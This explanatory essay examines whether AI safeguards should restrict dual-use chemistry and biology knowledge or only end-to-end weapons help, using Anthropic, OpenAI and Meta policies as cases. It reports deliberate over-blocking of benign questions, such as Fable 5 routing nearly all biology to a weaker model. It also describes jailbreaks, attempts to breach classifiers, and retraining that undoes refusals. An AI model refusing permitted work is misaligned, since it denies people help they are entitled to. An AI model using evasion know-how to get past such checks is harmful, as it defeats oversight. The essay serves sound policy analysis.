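# Should AI safeguards restrict component knowledge or only end-to-end harmful outcomes?

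## What an AI safeguard can restrict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about chemistry and biology. Their developers add safeguards to keep them from helping anyone make a chemical or biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure, in the model or the software around it, that limits the answers a user can get. Hardly anyone argues that a model should guide a person through building such a weapon. It is harder to decide whether a model should share the separate facts and techniques that a weapons project would draw on, since many of them also have everyday uses in medicine, farming and industry. A developer can withhold this information, or provide it and refuse only when the model would be helping with the weapon as a whole.

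A student might ask a chatbot why a certain class of pesticides is toxic to people. Pharmacology textbooks give the answer. Doctors rely on it to treat poisoned farm workers, and officials use it to decide how farmers may handle the chemicals. It also has some relevance to weapons, because certain nerve agents harm the body in a similar way. The student is very probably studying for an exam, but the chatbot receives only the question, and someone who intends harm could type the same words.

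Researchers call such knowledge dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by the company that develops Claude, gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

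### Facts, steps and whole projects

Component knowledge means a fact, technique or step that has lawful uses but could also form part of making a weapon. It can cover a request for a fact, such as the student's pesticide question, or for help with a step, such as a chemist's question about why a purification keeps failing. End-to-end assistance means help that carries a user through all or most of a weapons project, as when someone returns to a model for weeks, planning the work with it and bringing it each new problem.

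When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than before, it aimed those protections at "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic was not targeting single pieces of easily found information, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, though it expected the protections to block some of those too.

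The reasoning appears in Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Experts the company consulted, many from biosecurity, said that weapons projects take a long time, demand considerable skill and are prone to failure. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come through repeated exchanges over a long period. The experts also said that these projects often contain a critical step, or bottleneck, that is hard to pass without expert help. This complicates ranking requests by size, because one answer about a critical step may help a weapon-maker more than many answers about easy ones.

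Anthropic also counted only help that added to what people could already do without language models, which is usually called uplift. The student's answer gives almost no uplift on its own, since the same information is in a library, but patient troubleshooting of a failing experiment could give a lot. One of the main disputes is whether many answers that each give little uplift can add up to a lot.

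Thirteen months later, in June 2026, Anthropic restricted much more component knowledge when it launched the more capable Claude Fable 5. It wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough, and it kept the new model from answering most requests about biology and chemistry. It described these broad restrictions as temporary.

### Topic, purpose and user

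Whatever the size of the request, a safeguard needs a basis for acting on it, and the simplest is the topic. A rule that covers toxicology applies to any question on the subject, whoever sends it, so it does not require guessing anyone's intentions. The drawback is that it treats a poisons-unit doctor and a would-be poisoner alike.

A safeguard can instead go by apparent purpose, judging from the wording of a request and the conversation before it. If the student had begun by describing a plan to hurt someone, the same question would deserve a different answer. The weakness is that all this evidence comes from the user. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a person who wants a forbidden answer can invent an innocent context. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether it is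 safe to answer depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the question's content.

Wybitul therefore proposes to rely on identity, verified by credentials that are hard to fake. Users would need to pass an ID check for moderately sensitive categories and hold a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive. Developers already do some of this through tiered access, which gives verified users answers that the general public does not get. Under the 2025 protections, vetted organisations could obtain exemptions from certain automated blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a late-2026 model, directs life scientists to a verification programme where they can apply for advanced capabilities. Developers can also use identity to tighten a safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use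 requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The student in the example gains little from tiered access, since few undergraduates hold a biosafety certificate.

Chemical regulators faced the same choice decades earlier and answered it with two kinds of rules. List-based controls apply to named items or classes of items, whatever the user intends. Purpose-based controls apply to any item that someone intends to use for a forbidden purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, uses both.

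### How the tools work

Most developers begin with refusal training, which shapes the model's behaviour. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual method. The developer first trains the model on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward signal for further training. The knowledge stays in the model, so someone with access to the model's files can often undo this with a modest amount of further training. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

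Older refusal training taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request appeared. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with this approach using a question about igniting fireworks. The company's o3 model treated the question as harmless and gave full technical detail. The later GPT-5 declined to give the specifics, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' manuals, and offered more general help.

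The difference was in what OpenAI rewarded. For GPT-5 it penalised answers that broke its safety policies, more heavily for worse breaches, and scored the rest by how helpful they were. A refusal could still earn credit if it gave a reason and suggested a safe alternative. In OpenAI's tests GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, and its unsafe answers were less severe. With this approach, a developer can also restrict how much detail an answer gives. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) applies the idea to dual-use biology. The model gives the public high-level explanations but withholds step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting. The student would probably learn why the pesticides are toxic, but might get a much vaguer reply to a follow-up question about laboratory procedure.

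Many developers run classifiers outside the model. These are smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and flag those covered by a safeguard. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. Staff then use Claude to help generate many artificial requests and answers, both allowed and blocked, translate them into other languages and vary their style. They train the classifier on this material, adding ordinary harmless questions so that it does not flag too much harmless content.

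For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that "could be permissible" but also bore on the threats it had in mind. Component knowledge falls largely into the third group, so how much of it a safeguard restricts depends heavily on how the rules treat that group. Opus 4's classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Rules can also borrow categories from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemicals on Schedule 1, the convention's most tightly controlled list.

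When a classifier flags a request, the developer can block the answer or use fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The checks cover all of Fable 5's input, including uploaded files and web search results, so a document can trigger a switch even when the typed question would not. The less capable model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

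Fallback makes a mistaken flag less harmful, since the student still gets an answer from a weaker model. When Fable 5 launched, almost any biology question would have fallen back this way. Anthropic revised the classifier in August 2026 so that Fable 5 could answer more everyday health questions and help people learn biology "in an educational context", but toxicology requests would still fall back. A student's question about poisonous pesticides fits both descriptions, so the classifier's score determines which model answers it.

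Other checks happen after the model has answered. Anthropic runs slower monitoring systems over past conversations. They are more accurate than the live classifiers because no user is waiting for them to finish, but they cannot stop harmful information from reaching the user in those conversations. Since the launch of Fable 5, the company has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's monitoring can lead to human review, account suspension and, in extreme cases, a report to the police. Reviewers can consider a whole series of questions, where a live filter may judge only one exchange. They must also distinguish a weapons project from a doctoral thesis, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they will find it hard to define suspicious patterns without invading privacy or flagging honest research.

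A developer can also try to remove the knowledge from the model. It can filter the training data before building the model, or use "unlearning", which is further training intended to erase particular knowledge. Both methods affect every user, so the doctor cannot find out why the pesticides are toxic either. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that people can sometimes recover unlearned material with modest effort, and that a model may infer missing knowledge from related facts that remain.

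### False positives and missed requests

Any of these filters can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

A classifier typically produces a score, roughly its estimate of the probability that an exchange is harmful, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives the student's question a score of 0.4 and a carefully disguised harmful request 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, both get through, and the harmful request is a miss. With the threshold at 0.25, the system blocks both, and the student's question is a false positive. No threshold blocks only the harmful request, because the student's question has the higher score. More generally, lowering the threshold of a fixed classifier can only add to the requests it blocks, so it can reduce misses or increase false positives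 but never the reverse.

Developers choose their position on this scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably benign but that the classifiers block anyway to reduce the chance of missing harmful ones. For Fable 5, the company made this band much wider than in any earlier launch and accepted that it would frustrate users. The argument for a narrower margin is that harmless requests can far outnumber harmful ones. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, a system that wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand would block about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one it caught.

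A better classifier changes the scores themselves. If a new version gave the student 0.1 and the disguised request 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would handle both correctly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came close to testing this directly at Anthropic. They set an older and a newer system each to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and paid people to break through them with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers found fewer than half as many serious gaps per query in the newer system, which judged each answer together with the request that prompted it. The evidence is a little thin, since the newer system's figure rests on only two gaps and the two systems were guarding different models.

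The same researchers then put a classifier that uses little compute in front of a more accurate one. They set the first to flag readily, and it flagged about 10% of traffic, but a flag only sent the traffic to the second classifier. A harmless question could therefore be flagged at first and still be answered.

The results of the August 2026 revision of Fable 5's safeguards are harder to interpret. The revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, and the company credited a classifier that was better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. But Anthropic had also rewritten the rules to exempt more benign uses. It gave no comparable figure for missed requests and said only that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content.

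If the student and a would-be poisoner send exactly the same question, with nothing before it, a classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score, however good it is. To treat them differently, it needs information from outside the question, such as what else each of them has asked or who they are.

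## The case for restricting components

A developer that cannot tell legitimate users from malicious ones can withhold its best answers from both. Anthropic did this across most of biology and chemistry when it launched Claude Fable 5, and its reasons amount to an argument with four premises. Capable models now give real uplift to someone building a weapon. A serious actor can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Harmful and beneficial projects share many steps, so the content of a request often does not show which kind of project it belongs to. Finally, one missed case could be catastrophic, while blocking a question usually just delays the person who asked it.

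Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to restrict steps that almost everyone asks about innocently. All four can be disputed, and much of the evidence for and against them comes from Fable 5.

### The Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, and a small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic said it went beyond the narrower rule it had applied to earlier models because it was worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky biological research, and because models had become better at real scientific work.

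Anthropic's example came from gene therapy, which often uses adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. These viruses do not cause disease. Mythos-class models had to predict whether a modified virus would still assemble its outer shell. They did better than software built for protein problems, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill would be useful to a gene-therapy company, but Anthropic was concerned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic added that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is at most an early sign of that ability.

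Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier, which sent almost all biology questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, rather than delay the model for weeks or months to build a more precise one. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the new safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, but that figure covers all users and reveals little about how often biologists triggered them. The company conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the filters might block some benign requests at first.

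The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* describes Fable 5's over-blocking as a running joke, with one observer remarking that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Fable 5 was also unavailable for part of this period because Anthropic suspended access on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access.

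Anthropic released the revision on 7 August, after several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules with comments from internal and external experts. Fable 5 could now interpret a patient's lab results, discuss symptoms and give doctors more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, with Opus 5 as the new fallback. Anthropic said the model was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company described this as a change to its biology safeguards and announced nothing about chemistry questions.

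Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks. A month later, *Made with Fable 5.1* used the same figure for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different quantities, and if the second description is right, a virologist might have noticed no change. Neither version means that Anthropic reopened 85% of dual-use biology.

The research restrictions have remained in place through two new model releases. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards and still passes questions about life-science research and development to Opus models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes Fable's biology safeguards as strong and invites biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos instead. Professional researchers therefore still needed special permission five months after a launch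 with "temporary" restrictions, although the public could ask about their blood tests.

### Blocking harmless questions on purpose

Anthropic's August post sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign, and clearly benign. The classifier blocks the first two groups because of their content. It also blocks part of the third group as a safety margin.

A parent might ask how a factory makes measles vaccine. The answer is harmless at the level of detail a parent wants, but the question shares vocabulary with requests about growing viruses in a laboratory, so a crude classifier may have to block the parent's question to catch those requests. This margin of blocked harmless questions also gives some protection against disguised dangerous requests, which tend to fall close to the classifier's boundary. At launch the margin covered nearly the whole subject,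 and the August revision narrowed it.

A developer can therefore restrict component knowledge for two separate reasons. It may think the knowledge itself is too useful to a weapon-maker, as Anthropic thinks of much of virology, or it may have no objection to the knowledge but distrust its classifier. Better engineering can remove only the second reason, as it did for most everyday health questions within two months. Critics who cite the baby joke against component restrictions in general are mostly objecting to the margin left for classifier error.

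### How much help the model gives

The evidence for uplift is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the report on the model's abilities and risks released with it. For most tests with human participants, the company used an early version of the model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

In one exercise with a peaceful goal, six teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams scored higher than all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that plans this good would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

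Anthropic considered this its strongest evidence that the model might replace rare expertise. But there were only six teams, and all of them had the model, so there was no control group to show how the generalists would have done without it, only the graders' estimate.

Two other trials dealt directly with weapons. In the biological trial, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested their plans found critical gaps in every one. In the chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Participants rated the uplift as moderate, but the model made arithmetic errors and could not solve some practical problems. Anthropic did not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would have worked.

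This arguably falls well short of showing that Fable 5 would enable an attack, and Anthropic mostly agrees. It judged the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain. It said the model gave more help to users who already had more expertise, and could probably speed up a well-resourced team and improve the team's chances of success. The company also expected better tools and prompting to fix some of the weaknesses testers found in the model.

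I find a different gap in the evidence more troubling for a rule about components.

Anthropic's tests used long, multi-step tasks, and participants could return to the model at every stage. The results are evidence about end-to-end assistance, but they show little about how much a weapon-maker would gain from a few separate answers. The case for restricting those answers must therefore also rest on the other premises.

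### Why the rule was narrower in 2025

Anthropic also introduced the 2025 protections, which targeted extended help with weapons projects, and its reasoning about bottlenecks was much the same. The main change was whom the model could help.

The Anthropic system card distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. At the higher level, it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The 2025 protections address the lower level. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher level but said this was much less clear than for previous models, and it widened the restrictions without waiting for the model to reach that level.

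A novice would probably ask for guidance through most of the project, which gives a classifier many chances to detect it. An expert team can do most of the work itself and may ask for help with only a few hard research problems, each of which could have come from a university laboratory. A narrow rule therefore works much better against novices than against experts. Fable 5 uses both narrow and broad rules. Its older classifiers still block requests related to known weapons, and its newer, broader ones pass research biology to an Opus model.

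The fallback arrangement shows that the restriction depends on a model's capability. When Fable 5 declines a toxicology question, Opus 5 may well answer it. Anthropic is withholding the extra skill its strongest model would bring to the question, and evidently does not consider the fact itself too dangerous to share.

Diverting requests to a fallback model works only while that model is clearly weaker at the tasks that matter, and model rankings change quickly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks that Anthropic published in September, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error. These scores suggest that a developer has to keep checking the gap. They do not show that the two models are equally useful to a weapon-maker, because the benchmark covers more than biology and Opus 5 completed any biology tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted.

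### Disguise and shared steps

To support the premise about disguise, Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment by the US intelligence community, which considers it likely that several states have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. The assessment supports the claim that capable adversaries exist, but it is not evidence that any of them has disguised weapons work as research to get help from Claude. Anthropic's post describes no such case.

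Designing a public filter around states is also awkward, because a government with a weapons programme has its own scientists and may not need to fool a classifier. Anthropic accepted in the system card that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its files, but did not think such states were prioritising an attempt.

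The best reply is that many groups could write a convincing research question but could not steal from an AI company. A filter may still stop these groups, or at least leave them with a weaker model. It is much harder to say how many such groups there are and how many would try. The premise is plausible, since copying the language of a published paper takes little skill. But it rests on reasoning about what people could do, and there is no published count of what they have done.

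The premise about shared steps is better supported, both by vaccine-making and by the gene-therapy test, which shows that a single predictive skill has uses in medicine and in weapons.

The August revision suggests that the overlap covers much less of biology than the launch rule did. If the new classifier still generally catches dual-use research, as Anthropic said, then most of the questions people were asking did not involve the shared steps. The overlap can justify special treatment for parts of virology or toxicology, but it doesn't justify withholding an explanation of a cholesterol test.

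A defender of the launch rule could answer that the boundary was not known in June and took weeks of work to find. That is a fair defence of a temporary rule, but it also means that a developer who wants to keep a broad restriction should be able to say which shared steps it protects.

### Weighing a catastrophe against a delay

The case for restricting components depends heavily on the fourth premise, because developers can use it to decide how to act when evidence for the other three is limited.

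Blocking a question is worthwhile when the expected harm of answering it is greater than the harm of blocking it. The expected harm is the probability that the answer leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, multiplied by the harm of that catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe is a billion times as bad as blocking one question. The developer should then block any question whose answer has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it.

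The argument seems to justify too many restrictions if only the size of the catastrophe matters, since a large enough one could then justify blocking questions about bread yeast.

It still works because *q* can be extremely small. The value of *q* is the probability that the sender is building a weapon, multiplied by the probability that this answer turns a failing project into a successful one. For a question about bread yeast, the second probability is practically zero. For a harder question, suppose one sender in ten million is building a weapon and the answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rescuing the project. Then *q* is one in ten billion, and the developer should answer. If a more capable model gives better help and raises the chance of rescue to one in ten, while the stakes and the sender stay the same, *q* rises to one in a hundred million, and the developer should block the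 answer.

Nobody has published good estimates of these probabilities, so two people who agree on how bad a biological attack would be can still disagree about whether to answer a question on toxins. Falling back to a weaker model inconveniences harmless users less than refusing does, but it also prevents less harm, because the weapon-maker gets the weaker model's answer too.

Calling the harm a "delay" also understates it for some users. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Mythos 5.1 later designed molecules that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. In tests that outside organisations ran for Anthropic across 12 targets, nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Molecular design is one of the areas that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model. A parent with a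 blocked question about vaccines can look elsewhere in a minute, whereas a small drug company without access to Mythos may work more slowly for as long as the restriction lasts.

Anthropic gives vetted researchers access through its verification programme. In September the programme covered a set of US organisations, and Anthropic planned to add others in the US and abroad. The premise holds up reasonably well for the general public, but for professional researchers it depends on how quickly they can get access.

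### Taking the knowledge out of the model

A more drastic policy is to keep dual-use knowledge out of the model altogether, or to store it where the developer can remove it.

The simplest way to restrict component knowledge is to filter the training data. In earlier work, Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the text it used to train a model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. If a biosecurity laboratory needs a version that understands advanced virology, the developer has to train a second model, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

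The post describes an alternative called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. A language model consists of layers of artificial neurons, and training adjusts the numerical weights that connect them. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge. Training on ordinary text works as usual. When the model trains on a virology text, it can use its general knowledge to predict the words, but training adjusts only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module. The developer can later delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for a trusted laboratory. With four modules, each either kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible versions.

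The researchers first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories sorted by topic. They could remove any topic they chose, and each resulting version performed almost identically to a model trained from scratch without that topic. They then trained a larger model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering had, without harming general performance.

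They also checked whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training the model on a small amount of harmful data. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method applied after ordinary training had only suppressed the knowledge, and a little further training brought it back. In a third experiment, with seven models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), GRAM matched filtering at every size. The protection also became relatively harder to get around as the models grew.

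These results are encouraging but early. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether they could help with a laboratory task. Nobody has tried GRAM on the largest models, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

If filtering virology out of the training data did work at full scale, it would defeat disguised requests, because a cover story cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. However, it would worsen the problem of steps shared by harmless and harmful work. A classifier can let a biology student's easy virology questions through, but a model without the knowledge could not answer them. Developers must also decide which training texts count as virology, so they would have to draw the difficult line when selecting training data instead of when judging users' questions.

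Anthropic acknowledges that dual-use knowledge might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Its own gene-therapy test gives some reason to worry about this, because the Mythos-class models predicted the behaviour of modified viruses without specific training for the task. If they did so by reasoning from general biology, removing texts about dangerous viruses might leave much of the skill in place.

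The switch also creates a security risk. A developer that offers the full version to trusted laboratories has to store it, and a thief who copied it would get the virology module too. Filtering avoids this risk because no version with that knowledge exists, which means laboratories working on vaccines can't use one either.

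## The case for restricting only help with whole weapons projects

A narrower policy leaves most facts and techniques available and tries only to stop a model from guiding someone through a whole weapons project. It hinders far fewer legitimate users. It also makes sense as protection if a would-be weapon-maker needs a lot of help and gains little from any single answer. Anthropic based its May 2025 protections on this view, the year before it restricted most biology for Fable 5.

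### The 2025 rule

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections targeted extended help with weapons projects. Anthropic said it was not trying to block common facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent.

Anthropic also chose to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording prompts that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a universal one works on many questions across a whole field. Anthropic did not aim to block jailbreaks that produce only one forbidden answer.

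Both exclusions follow from Anthropic's view that a weapon-maker needs repeated help over a long period. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimated that someone without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A single formula would bring that person little closer to a weapon.

The estimate also affects how reliable a safeguard has to be. Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available one day in every five to ten, or less, which is at worst about ten weeks a year. That would be alarming if one afternoon with the model were enough, but it is easier to accept if a weapon-maker needs the model for months and keeps losing access.

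The record turned out better than that, with one large exception. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the launch, although fixing the ones that testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped. But the classifiers did not run on traffic from about 50,000 people on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026, so those people needed no jailbreak, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

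Anthropic had practical reasons for a narrow rule too. Its policy required safeguards that hold up against persistent misuse. It interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and argued that the drawbacks of much more restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits. A narrow rule also gives fewer people a reason to try to get around it. Anthropic expected limited interest in finding jailbreaks because its classifiers covered few applications and users with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. A classifier that blocked all of toxicology would give toxicologists a reason to look for jailbreaks.

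Although sarin is used as an example, the new filters covered only biological weapons at launch. The model's refusal training applied to questions about chemical weapons, but no specialised classifier did. Anthropic later explained that it put biology first because a biological attack could start a pandemic, whereas a chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give others a chance to detect them. The experts behind the reasoning about long projects also came largely from biosecurity, so that reasoning is weaker support for the same rule in chemistry.

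Anthropic adopted ASL-3 before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it. In February 2026, it wrote that its protected models "potentially" crossed the threshold of significant help to people with basic technical training. By June, it was treating its newest model as having crossed that threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the risk assessment for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic now treats several models this way and focuses on help for experts. The 2025 estimate of dozens of queries was about beginners, so it doesn't show how much help an expert would need.

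### Meta's outcomes-led framework

Meta also concentrates on whole projects, but it starts from a possible catastrophe and works back to the model, an approach it calls "outcomes-led". Meta uses this approach in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop and release.

Meta's list of catastrophes includes the spread of known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta works out threat scenarios for how this might happen. In one, a small cell gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex chemical or biological work. Meta then identifies the enabling capabilities a model would need for that scenario, such as doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts. Finally, it tests the model and judges whether the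 model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, meaning be a material factor in the outcome.

Two further chemical and biological outcomes involve skilled groups: the spread of high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents, and the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta includes an outcome only if testers can simulate a plausible path to it, the harm would be catastrophic and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and the outcome is out of reach with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Anthropic's 2025 analysis used a similar baseline, the tools attackers had in 2023. Under either standard, a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would give it too, but repeating a formula that was in libraries long before chatbots gives attackers nothing new.

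Meta says it starts with outcomes because the catastrophes worth preventing change more slowly than models' abilities. It also points out that the path to a catastrophe is usually complex and depends on much besides the model, so it tries to simulate the path from end to end. A model is not high-risk just because it knows a lot about toxicology.

The assessment puts a model at one of three levels. A model is "moderate or lower" if it has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any scenario. It is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one. It is "critical" if it could contribute to one even while Meta is still developing it, or if its release could make a scenario possible in a way that Meta cannot mitigate.

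In the first version of the framework, from February 2025, a model reached the high level only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the model was essential to it. Meta would not release such a model. Under the 2026 version, a model reaches the high level more easily, but Meta can release it once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta therefore relies more on safeguards, many of which act on individual answers.

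### From a threshold to a refusal

Meta applies its threshold to a model as a whole, usually before adding safeguards, to find out how much protection the model needs. A refusal rule applies to each request after release. The refusal rule, not the threshold, determines whether the student from the first section gets an answer about why certain pesticides are toxic.

Most large developers have a threshold of this general kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that its members use slight variations of one core test: whether a model, compared with other resources, significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Some members define the test by what a model can do, which is easier to measure. Others define it by an outcome, which connects it more directly to harm but requires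 realistic scenarios that are hard to write. The Forum advises companies to use the threshold mainly to decide when they need more assessment or more safeguards, and does not tell them which questions to refuse.

A test about whole projects can lead a company to block components, as happened with Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's AI assistant, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes Meta's April 2026 assessment of the model, which tested dual-use knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting as well as abilities closer to weapons work. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards would materially contribute to one of its scenarios, so it rated the chemical and biological risk as high. It then added safeguards, including refusals on "dangerous or dual-use topics of concern", and released the model with a rating of moderate or lower.

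Some of the other safeguards were aimed more at stopping projects. Meta set up systems to detect and deter persistent malicious use and to monitor the long-term behaviour of possible attackers. But the case for release also included topic refusals, which affect innocent users too.

Meta's refusal tests also give developers a reason to restrict components. One test, BioTIER, covers information that could support the development of biological weapons. Meta's example of its standard for models above the moderate level requires a refusal or a safe response to at least 80% of the requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical adversarial attacks. Muse Spark scored 98% without such attacks. A developer can raise this kind of score by making a model refuse more requests for components, and a model that refused every biology question would score 100%. Developers therefore also need to measure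 how often the model refuses harmless questions.

Companies with similar thresholds can also release models that behave very differently. When Meta ran BioTIER on other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95%, GPT-5.4 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%. Their developers had all published some version of the same core threshold a year earlier. Part of the difference may come from safeguards that didn't work as intended, so the scores are an imperfect guide to what each company meant to allow.

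Anthropic's narrow rule had a similar tendency. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its protections often blocked the sarin question, though they were not meant to. In February 2026 it described its refusal lines as "quite broad" on the relevant topics. A classifier has to act on individual requests, and it sees a weapons project only as a series of them, so it is hard to avoid blocking some components. Under the narrow policy, however, a developer has to justify each of those blocks by showing that it helps stop a project, and should drop the block once it has a better way to stop the project.

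### How much a few answers could help

The narrow policy is based on two assumptions. One is that help with individual parts of a weapons project adds little to what a person could do anyway. The other is that a developer can recognise the whole project in time to stop it.

There is a good argument for the first assumption when the user is a beginner. Knowing a fact is very different from being able to use it in a laboratory, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that information may not be enough without laboratory access and dangerous materials. A beginner who gets a correct answer to one question still needs answers to all the others, and may not know what to ask.

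The main objection, which Anthropic raised against its own rule in 2025, is that a non-expert might get a useful plan from the model in a short exchange and then spend months carrying it out without further help. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely this was. It thought someone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from sustained advice, and it provisionally left short exchanges out of its main analysis. It also said its protection was weaker against threats that needed only a little guidance.

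That reply is only a partial answer to the objection, because a short exchange can be much less useful than sustained advice and still be useful enough to be dangerous. This matters most when the exchange helps with a critical step. Anthropic repeated the assumption and the doubt in almost the same words in February 2026, so nine months of running the safeguards had not resolved the question. Uplift studies test the assumption more directly.

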